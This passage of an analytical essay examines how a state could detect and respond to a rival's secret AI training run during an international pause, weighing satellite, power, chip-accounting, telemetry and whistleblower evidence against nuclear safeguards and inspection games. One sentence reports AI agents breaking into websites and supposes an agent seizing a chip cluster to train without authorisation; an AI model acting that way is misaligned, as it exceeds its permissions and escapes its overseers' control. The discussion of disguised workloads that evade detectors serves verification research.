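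A will rarely know the remaining time to the day, so in practice the threshold falls gradually. It is 96.6 per cent when waiting for inspectors carries no risk ($q = 0$), 89.3 per cent when $q$ is 5 per cent, and 83.1 per cent when $q$ is 10 per cent. When $q$ reaches about 16 per cent, the threshold reaches 77.6 per cent, the value from the original ladder. It stays there because the pause is now the best alternative to a strike, so the risk of waiting for inspectors no longer affects the comparison.

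Once the remaining breakout time is shorter than the lead time, the strike can no longer prevent the loss of 100 and only adds to it, so even certainty about the violation would not justify it on these grounds. A might still want to punish B, deter other states or destroy the chips that B would use to run the finished model. Each aim would need its own loss table. The case for destroying the chips is weak because, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

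In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement much like the one between A and B. He similarly concludes that discovering a run after B has trained and copied the model gives A "information, not a warning". He argues that the agreement should include checks during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences. These would give A more time by starting the investigation earlier or reducing the delay before a response.

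In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the time available to act on a secret advance is the rival's catch-up time minus the time needed to implement a response. In the main example, a one-month implementation delay makes the agreement unworkable at month 14.8 instead of about month 19, and a two-month delay makes it unworkable at month 10.9.

### Why the AI clock is hard to read

A has to estimate the remaining breakout time from when the run started, how long it will take and what counts as the end, all of which are uncertain.

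A breakout may begin without a visible trace. If the chips by the dam were already serving customers, B could switch them to training overnight without changing the building. A also can't assume that it saw the chips arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a survey by the research institute Epoch AI identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although the survey covered only large sites and traced many more chips to an owner. Estimates of Iran's breakout time could at least start from a uranium stockpile that inspectors had weighed.

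To estimate how long a training run would take, A could start with commercial practice. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer could wait and start with better hardware and algorithms. The 90 per cent interval for that limit is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. A violator also has different priorities from a company, and might use fewer chips for longer to avoid attention or rush to finish before anyone looks.

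A rough calculation for the building by the dam shows how quickly the answer can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Suppose the building holds 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, based on figures in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. If B gets useful work out of 40 per cent of that capacity, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take 292 days.

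Better algorithms would shorten that run. The table shows how long an equivalent run would take on the same chips after a year of progress at different rates. The last column gives $q$ for a three-week inspection, assuming the alarm is equally likely to come at any point in the run and counting only violations that an immediate response could still stop.

| Efficiency gain over the year | Length of the run | Chance that waiting is too long |
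|---|---|---|
| None | 292 days | 7% |
| 2 times | 146 days | 15% |
| 3 times | 97 days | 24% |
| 6 times | 49 days | 54% |
| 10 times | 29 days | 100% |

The official at 26.9 per cent should still wait for the inspectors if the gain is threefold, but she should demand a pause at once if it is sixfold, even though the building and the evidence are the same.

Published estimates vary too much to settle which row is right. Epoch AI uses a reduction of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range from a 2024 study. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls this method quite unreliable. A hidden site may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress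 in AI* (2025) finds that the gains may depend on scale and be largest for developers with the most computing power.

Breakout time includes more than the final training run, because developers experiment before they start it. A country that is copying others' methods should in theory need fewer experiments. Epoch AI checked this against the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and only MiniMax's figures fitted the theory, so A has little evidence to rely on here either.

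Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. In Gan's example, both countries stop advancing their models but keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. An alarm that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be too slow after the first year. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, which suggests that breakout time would shrink more slowly, although that figure covers chips sold rather than installed. How much catching up matters is also an assumption. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes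 the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after the pause ends.

For practical purposes, A's deadline falls some time before the training run is due to end, and A can't tell how long before. Developers save intermediate versions of a model throughout training, and Barnett notes that the leading openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. B could move an almost finished model out of the building and complete it elsewhere, so a strike in the final week might achieve much less than the loss table assumes. Nobody has found a way for B to prove that it has deleted every copy.

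### Choosing without knowing the deadline

An average estimate of the remaining time can mislead A badly. If analysts were sure that B needed another 45 days, a three-week inspection would be safe, and the official who puts the chance of a violation at 26.9 per cent would face an expected loss of 7.05. But suppose that B's chips arrived in one of two shipments, so that a forbidden run was equally likely to have 15 or 75 days left. The average is still 45 days, but waiting for the inspection now has a 50 per cent chance of letting a real violation succeed. This raises the expected loss to 17.9, so she should demand the pause instead, which has an expected loss of 13.9.

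In this situation, evidence about timing can be as useful as evidence about guilt. If A could find out which shipment supplied the building, it would demand a pause in the 15-day case and inspect in the 75-day case. Its expected loss, averaged over the two cases, would be about 10.5. The shipping records could therefore reduce A's expected loss by up to 3.4, even if A learned nothing from them about whether B is cheating.

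The two shipments also violate an assumption of Frazier and Yu's proof, which is that the longer the deadline takes to arrive, the more likely it is to arrive soon. Here, if the 15-day date passed and A could establish that no run had finished, any run still under way would have about 60 days left. A would again have time for an inspection, so its strike threshold should go back up. Establishing that no run had finished would be difficult, though, because a completed model need not leave any outward sign.

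Barnett argues that AI development has no clear "points of no return", so governments should act early rather than wait for signals that may come too late. That is good advice for the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, because they cost relatively little and work best if they are in place before a crisis. It is a much weaker argument for striking early, because uncertainty about the deadline does not reduce the harm from bombing a data centre that was complying with the agreement.

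### Does a short clock justify acting on weak evidence?

Suppose an intelligence chief tells A's cabinet that B will finish in two weeks and that there is no longer time to demand strong proof. At a posterior of 26.9 per cent, the best option had been the three-week inspection, which would now take too long. The strike is no better than before, because a mistaken strike does as much damage with two weeks left as with two months left. The best response is now the pause.

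The intelligence chief would have a better argument if the milder responses were slower than the strike. Suppose negotiating a pause takes a month and closer monitoring takes several weeks to produce proof, while missiles could be ready in ten days. With two weeks left, A could only strike or do nothing, and the strike threshold would fall to the 41.4 per cent that applies to that choice. A government that takes the danger seriously should therefore arrange a faster pause procedure in advance. Even without one, a strike at 26.9 per cent would be the wrong choice.

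## How much different kinds of evidence of an AI violation prove

The likelihood ratio of 18 for the alarm at the building by the dam was invented. A would need the test's actual detection and false-alarm rates to calculate a real one. Researchers have measured these rates for only a few kinds of evidence, mostly in small experiments. For several important kinds, nobody appears to have published either rate.

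### Satellite images and power records

Satellite images show buildings, power lines and, most usefully, cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

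Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. Their evidence is one small test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. They give no false-alarm rate, so the test doesn't yield a likelihood ratio. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

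The classifier would also be little help at the dam. It can tell whether a building is a data centre, which A already suspects of this one, but not whether it is being used for forbidden runs.

Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. No published study appears to have measured how often analysts would mistake such sites for AI data centres.

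Satellites may be most useful before a site starts operating. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat of a working underwater site except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be much more visible because it requires a shipyard that can make pressure vessels and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. Spotting construction would give A more time but would prove less, since nothing has been trained in an unfinished data centre.

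### Screening 10,000 buildings

False alarms outnumbered real ones even when 50 of A's 1,000 sites were violating, and they do so by more when violations are rarer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW. Suppose A screens 10,000 candidate buildings, and exactly one houses a forbidden run. A's test detects 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of innocent sites, so its likelihood ratio is 90, five times that of the alarm at the dam.

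The test will flag about 100 buildings that don't house the violation and probably the one that does. Each flagged building has only a 0.9 per cent chance of housing the violation, below even the 2.4 per cent threshold for closer monitoring in A's original ladder. A should first look for an easier second check, such as electricity records it already has.

A second check with the same error rates as the first will clear almost all of the innocent buildings if the two checks' errors are independent.

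| Checks that flag the building | Innocent buildings still flagged | Chance that the violation is still flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 73% | 98.6% |

By the thresholds in the original ladder, two flags justify demanding a pause and three justify a strike. But each extra check may miss the violation. If A drops a building as soon as it passes one check, it has a 27 per cent chance of dropping the one in violation by the third check. A should instead keep a tally of each building's results and go on watching a building with two flags and one clear result, which still has a 7.6 per cent chance of being in violation.

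The table also assumes that A knows there is a violation somewhere. If A thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of one, two flags on a building raise the probability that it is the violating site to 13.9 per cent, which is too low for a pause. A higher size limit in the agreement would help, because there are fewer large sites to screen. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. With 1,000 candidates and one violation, a single flag on a site would raise the probability that it is the violating one to 8.3 per cent.

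### Chips that are missing from the records

A state can also track AI chips through records of production, sales and shipments, which show who bought them and sometimes where they went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers this approach to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and developers can spread one training run across many small sites.

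Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is a hundred times the 10,000 chips we assumed for the building by the dam. A worldwide inventory would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,000 to show that 10,000 were missing.

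A gap in the records can have many causes besides a secret government project. Owners lose paperwork, scrap broken chips and sell old ones. Chips may also have been smuggled. BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, has warned companies about illegal schemes to divert advanced chips, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain among resellers and distributors. Nobody appears to have published how often a complying state would fail to account for several thousand chips, so no likelihood ratio can be calculated here either.

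The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began a diversion effort a year before an agreement, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader's comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes these figures. The range is an 80 per cent interval, and according to the post, members of the team had different intuitions. For a total of 20.2 million chips, it would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The estimate covers the size of a hidden project, but not the chance of detecting it or how much ambiguous evidence the United States would have.

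### Monitoring chips that B has declared

Monitoring is easier if B has declared a data centre and allows sensors inside. The sensors must then distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests). In Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier that used the chips' own operating readings was 98.2 per cent accurate overall. On the deliberately disguised workloads that were hardest to recognise, it was between 43 and 87 per cent accurate.

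An accuracy figure is not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. If half the workloads in a test are training, an accuracy of 98.2 per cent could mean 1.8 per cent false alarms and 1.8 per cent misses, for a ratio of about 55. It could also mean no misses and 3.6 per cent false alarms, for a ratio of about 28. A needs the two rates separately, for the kind of violator it expects to face.

The choice of innocent workloads used to test a detector matters just as much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) set three detection rules to flag 1 per cent of ordinary inference by mistake, then tried them on modelled power traces of other workloads. All five workloads that involved no training scored as training. Every rule flagged all the traces from one of these, an inference service whose requests came in regular bursts. Yet two of the rules flagged only 59 and 47 per cent of the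 traces from an asynchronous training run, in which the chips do not all work in step.

If A knew that B's data centre was doing one or the other, alarms from those two rules would have likelihood ratios of 0.59 and 0.47, making a violation slightly less probable. Power meters can still be useful, since in the same study they detected most disguised training runs within a day and missed about one in seven in the worst case. But a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies only to the innocent activity on which it was measured.

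Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to false alarms. Its classifier uses physical signals from the hardware, with a threshold high enough that it labels no genuine inference or non-AI workload as training. But a sample with no false alarms doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If there are none in $n$ independent trials, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is about 1 per cent for 300 trials.

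The existing experiments are too small to rule out error rates that would matter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used 62 runs and 23.4 hours of recordings. Even if all 62 runs had been innocent and set off no alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5 per cent. The AI model in those runs had 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion.

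That study also notes that earlier ones used recordings of five seconds to a minute, whereas a real monitor would have to watch for hours. Errors add up over that time. A monitor that judged each minute separately, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would raise about 14 false alarms a day on each chip.

### Repeating the work that B declared

A more direct check is to repeat some of B's declared work and see whether it produces the declared result. Inspectors would also add up the computing time that each job needed. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the time available on B's chips, too little is left for a forbidden run.

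Inspectors can catch widespread cheating by repeating a small sample of the declared jobs. If 1 per cent of those jobs are false and inspectors repeat 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false job. That is also their chance of catching the cheating if repeating a false job always exposes it. This check doesn't cover chips that B never declared.

Even honest records will not match perfectly. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on AI chips, and large training runs often break down. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day Llama 3 run with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Inspectors would have to decide how much lost time is normal before they could treat missing hours as suspicious. There appear to be no published error rates for this kind of check.

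B will also be reluctant to hand its models and code to A. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having inspectors repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but calls this "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating calculations on several machines and comparing the results, which would avoid the need for mutually trusted chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verifying rules on AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

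*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only coarse figures, such as the total amount of training or its share of B's computing, provides little information about compliance. A state could report plausible totals and still be training a forbidden model.

Nuclear verification gives some reason to hope that a mature system would work better than these early experiments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports that the strongest systems in three categories of treaty had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed some. But a few successes don't establish a high detection rate. A system that caught three violations out of three could have a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and any violations that remain secret are missing from the count.

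### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

An engineer who works in a data center may know what its chips are used for, which satellites can't see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Neither paper supports its view with measured error rates.

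The number of people who know about a violation could greatly affect the chance that someone reports it. MIRI argues that a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that nobody could guarantee their silence. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the violation. With 20 people, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent, and with 200 it is 87 per cent. The chance would be lower for a government that picks its staff for loyalty and watches them closely.

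That calculation covers only detection. An employee with a grudge, or someone who has misunderstood an authorised project, can also accuse a data centre that is complying. Interviews have the same problem, because innocent staff may contradict each other or refuse to discuss commercial secrets. To estimate a likelihood ratio, A would need to know how often innocent sites face such accusations or give such interviews, and no record of this exists for AI agreements.

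Intercepted messages and stolen documents can also reveal a project's purpose, but they may be forged. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. If convincing forgeries become common, documents that appear to prove a violation will turn up more often when there is none, which will lower their likelihood ratio.

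Governments may detect more than the published research suggests. When commercial satellite images exposed Chinese missile silos, US Strategic Command had probably known about them for a long time, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources. A might likewise have better evidence than it can show other countries, but they would then have to take A's word for the error rates.

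### When two pieces of evidence count as one

In the screening example, A could multiply the likelihood ratios because the two checks made independent errors. The general rule for two pieces of evidence, $E_1$ and $E_2$, is

$$\text{combined ratio} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid \text{violation})}{P(E_1 \mid \text{compliance})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{violation})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{compliance})}$$

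The second fraction is the likelihood ratio of $E_2$ once A has $E_1$. It equals the ordinary likelihood ratio of $E_2$ if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. This means that seeing one doesn't change the probability of the other, both among complying states and among violators.

Suppose A's intelligence service receives a report that B is running a forbidden project by the dam, and a friendly country then passes on a similar report. In this example, each report has a likelihood ratio of 6. If A multiplies the two ratios, it gets 36, which raises the probability of a violation from a prior of 2 per cent to 42 per cent, well above the threshold for a pause.

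But both reports came from the same informant. If the friendly country simply forwarded his story, its report would have arrived whether the story was true or false. The second fraction is then 1, the combined ratio stays at 6, and the probability of a violation is 10.9 per cent. If the friendly country questioned him first, and it passes on 90 per cent of true stories and 60 per cent of false ones, its report multiplies the ratio by 1.5. This raises the probability to 15.5 per cent, still too low for a pause. Intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion had a similar problem with shared sources.

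Two sensors can also give false alarms for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, and a cloud over a building indeed won't affect its electricity meter. But a cryptocurrency mine needs a lot of both power and cooling, so it sets off both detectors. If half of the 100 false alarms in the screening example come from sites like this, a second check will leave about 50 innocent buildings rather than one. The chance that a building flagged twice is the violation then falls from 44.8 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

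Different layers of verification can also miss a violation for the same reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers, ranging from security features in the chips to national intelligence. If each layer independently missed 10 per cent of violations, all six would miss only one violation in a million. But a government that can keep its staff silent may also be good at deceiving sensors. If there is a 5 per cent chance that B can defeat every layer, A has at least a 5 per cent chance of missing a violation, however many layers it adds.

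### What it means if B refuses an inspection

After the alarm, A's best option was often a challenge inspection, but B may refuse it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that other countries could then presume B is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption should be weaker the more often complying states also refuse inspections.

If 95 per cent of violators would refuse, the official who had put the probability of a violation at 26.9 per cent would update that estimate as follows.

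| Complying states that would refuse | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability of a violation after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 87.5% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 58.3% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 41.1% |
| 95% | 1 | 26.9% |

A state's refusal to allow an inspection could be strong enough evidence of a violation to justify a strike, or it could be no evidence, depending on how often complying states would refuse in order to protect their secrets. There is no record of this, because no AI agreement has given anyone a right to inspect.

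A can learn more by making a request that a complying state would find easy to accept. It could offer to send inspectors from a neutral country, or to use devices vetted by both governments that reveal only whether a large training run has taken place. If the offer protects B's secrets, few complying states should turn it down, so a refusal becomes much stronger evidence of a violation. But the offer changes very little if B thinks the devices could be used to steal its models.

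B's agreement to an inspection is also evidence. If half of complying states and 5 per cent of violators would let inspectors in, B's agreement alone lowers the probability of a violation from 26.9 to 3.5 per cent. B knows this, so if it is violating the agreement, it might accept an inspection in principle and then spend weeks arguing about visas. A should therefore count B's acceptance as evidence only if inspectors reach the building in time.

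An agreement could also make the refusal a breach. A could then respond to the refusal without claiming to know what is in the building, although the breach would not make a secret training run any more likely.

### When a company or an AI agent caused the signal

Even proof that a forbidden run took place may not show who was responsible. Epoch AI's entry for *Google Omaha*, a data centre in Nebraska, estimates that it has the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 MW of power for its computers. The entry lists Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

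Underwater sabotage has raised the same difficulty. Teague and colleagues cite the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which were damaged in 2022. Denmark, Germany and Sweden confirmed that deliberate explosions had caused the damage, but it was much harder to establish who was responsible.

A company might have started the run at the building by the dam without telling B's government, or an AI agent might have started it without telling the company. OpenAI's agents broke into websites this year, and an agent that took over a cluster of chips could produce the same heat and power use as a run that B's leaders had ordered. The thermal images would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for telling these cases apart.

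Under the international law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. An AI agreement could set a stricter rule and make B responsible for every large training run on its territory. An unauthorised run would then be a violation even if a company carried it out without B's direction, but A would still have to decide whether to treat it as cheating by B or as a failure to supervise the company.

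Suppose A thinks that half of all forbidden runs at such a site would be unauthorised. The probability of a violation is still 26.9 per cent, but the probability that B's government ordered it is only 13.5 per cent. A should use the higher figure when deciding whether to demand a pause, because the run is dangerous whoever started it, and a government that didn't know about it might be glad to help stop it. If A is considering sanctions to punish B's leaders, it should use the lower figure.

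B's reaction to a private warning could help to show whether its government ordered the run or knew nothing about it. Suppose 80 per cent of governments that knew nothing would let inspectors in within days, compared with 10 per cent of those that had ordered the run. If B let inspectors in that quickly and they found a forbidden run, the chance that its government had ordered it would fall from 50 to 11 per cent. B's reaction to a public accusation would be less informative, because an innocent government might refuse inspections to avoid looking weak.

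## Nuclear material accounting: false-alarm rates fixed in advance

Researchers have measured few of the error rates that A would need to judge evidence about an AI data centre. Nuclear inspectors are better placed, because they have spent decades weighing and counting the material that states declare and testing whether any is missing. Their employer, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks that states are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. It chooses the tests' false-alarm rate before seeing the results, so it can't quietly raise the standard of proof for a friendly state or lower it for an unpopular one.

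### Turning a political aim into numbers

The political aim of nuclear safeguards is to detect a state taking nuclear material for a bomb while there is still time to respond. To plan inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to decide how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors must detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the current definitions and figures.

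The amount that matters is the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which includes an allowance for losses during manufacture.

The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. These estimates assume the state has already built its workshops and tested the rest of the weapon. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA wanted detection times to roughly match these figures, but accepted longer ones for states it had cleared of hidden activities. The 2022 edition defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available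 to detect one step on the way to a bomb.

The agency uses the amount and the time limit to set two goals for a nuclear plant. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has removed 8 kg over an accounting period, even gradually. The timeliness goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has removed 8 kg at once during the year, which requires checks between the main stocktakes.

Inspectors pursue a detection target partly by choosing how many items to measure. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a thief has to empty four cans to get 8 kg. The agency's formula for the sample size is

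$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of cans, $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing the theft, and $D$ the number of cans the thief has to empty. The agency commonly uses target probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. In this store, they require inspectors to measure 11, 32 and 88 cans.

The formula gives only the chance of picking at least one emptied can, so the chance of detecting the theft can be lower than the 90 per cent target. If the thief has refilled the cans with something similar, and the instrument detects the substitution 80 per cent of the time, measuring 88 cans gives a detection probability of about 83 per cent. If the thief instead took 40 grams from every can, every can in the sample would be short, but perhaps by too little for the instrument to detect.

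| Quantity | Current figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity of plutonium | 8 kg | Planning assumption |
| Time to convert pure plutonium compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | Estimate that assumes a well-prepared state |
| Detection probability, "high" level | 90% | Target, which inspectors may not achieve |
| False-alarm rate | 1%, given as an example | Choice made before the test |
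| Measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant | 1% | Accuracy that the agency considers achievable in normal operation |

None of these figures measures how often the agency has caught real thefts. Even the false-alarm rate is accurate only if analysts have estimated the measurement error correctly. If the true error is 20 per cent larger than they estimated, a test designed for 1 per cent false alarms will produce 2.6 per cent.

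### The test for missing material

At the end of each accounting period, the plant's operator measures the stock and compares it with what the books say should be there:

$$\text{missing} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for". For sealed fuel rods it should be exactly zero, because inspectors can count them. In a plant that dissolves fuel and pumps it through pipes, the result is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. It can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

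Inspectors therefore need to know how large a gap measurement error alone could produce. If nothing is missing, the measured gap follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard error of $\sigma$. If 8 kg is missing, the same curve is centred on 8 kg.

To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors must set the cut-off at $1.645\sigma$. To detect a loss of 8 kg with a probability of 90 per cent, the cut-off must also be at least $1.282\sigma$ below 8 kg. Both conditions hold only if

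$$\sigma \le \frac{8}{1.645+1.282} \approx 2.7\text{ kg}$$

The alarm then sounds when the measured gap exceeds about 4.5 kg. Its likelihood ratio is 90/5 = 18, the same as for the hypothetical alarm at the building by the dam. At the 1 per cent false-alarm rate the agency now gives as its example, the ratio rises to 90, but the standard error must be no more than 2.2 kg.

### Why a large reprocessing plant fails the test

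A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. According to IPFM, an international group of experts on nuclear materials, Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, or 8 kg roughly every nine hours. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard error over a year would be 80 kg, about 30 times too large to reliably detect a loss of 8 kg.

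| False-alarm rate | Gap that sets off the alarm | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss that inspectors would detect 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 132 kg | 6.1% | 234 kg |
| 1% | 186 kg | 1.3% | 289 kg |

An alarm would be only about 1.2 times as likely if 8 kg had been stolen as if nothing had been stolen, or 1.3 times at the stricter setting, so it would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a theft had occurred. A yearly test would also come far too late, since a prepared state could convert separated plutonium within weeks.

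The operator can reduce the error by closing the accounts more often. With an error of 1 per cent, keeping the standard error below 2.7 kg means closing the accounts each time about 273 kg has passed through the plant, or about every 12 days. The IAEA calls this "near real time accountancy". A working plant can't empty its pipes that often, so the operator has to estimate some of what is inside them.

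Frequent tests would help detect a thief who takes 8 kg at once, but they would also produce more false alarms. With 29 independent tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest plant has a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If a thief spreads the 8 kg evenly over the year, the chance of at least one alarm rises only to 84 per cent, so an alarm at some point during the year is weak evidence of this kind of theft.

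The agency therefore doesn't rely on accounting alone. In 2001 it described accounting as its fundamental measure, with containment (such as seals) and surveillance (such as cameras) as important complements. Footage of someone carrying out a flask is useful however large the plant's measurement error is.

Accounting for AI chips could be easier in this respect, because inspectors can count chips one by one. A complete count at a declared data centre should therefore leave no gap. Searching sales records for undeclared chips would bring back the measurement problem.

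### What the agency does after an alarm

An alarm leads to an investigation. Inspectors can compare the plant's records with the state's reports, look for bookkeeping mistakes and check the operator's explanation for the gap. If they find that a container holds less than the operator declared, they can take another sample. Analysts also look at earlier periods, because a plant where no material has been diverted should have gains as well as losses. The agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, might decide only later whether the state has broken its agreement.

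The agency keeps the false-alarm rate low to limit the number of discrepancies that its inspectors must investigate. It does so even though these early steps are near the bottom of the response ladder, where it would make sense to act on fairly weak evidence.

### Announcing the inspection rule first

A state that knows how the test works can use that knowledge to decide whether to steal, and how. The test as described so far leaves this out, because it treats theft as a fact for inspectors to discover. Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose the best reply to the other. The field began with disarmament problems in the 1960s (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

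One of the earliest inspection games was devised by the American mathematician Melvin Dresher. In it, an inspector can make fewer visits than there are periods to watch. In a version with two months and one visit, the state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector always came in the second month, the state would cheat in the first. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first month with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. Cheating immediately then gives the state an average gain of one third. Waiting also gives it one third, because it can cheat safely in the second month if the visit has already happened.

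The state is therefore indifferent between the two plans. If the inspector's losses are exactly the state's gains, the state cheats in the first month with a probability of one third, and its chance of cheating over the two months is 56 per cent. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector who prefers compliance to catching a violator can do better by committing to the plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalises this result. With that commitment, the state complies as long as an inspection remains, even though the inspection plan is unchanged. In the two-month example, the state cheats only if the inspector has already visited, which reduces the chance of a violation to 33 per cent.

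Dresher's inspector never makes a mistake, but a test for missing plutonium can give a wrong result. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir dealt with this. For each false-alarm rate, the inspector finds the test with the lowest miss rate against the state's best method of cheating. The inspector then chooses the false-alarm rate, taking into account how it will affect the state's decision whether to cheat.

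Announcing the rule matters because an inspector who trusts the state has a reason to ignore alarms. If the state is almost certainly complying, nearly every alarm is false, and following one up wastes time and causes offence. But if the state expects inspectors to ignore alarms, it has a reason to cheat. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) let the inspector announce a test and commit to it before the state decides whether to comply. When the timing of detection does not matter, the inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm rate at which complying is at least as good for the state as cheating.

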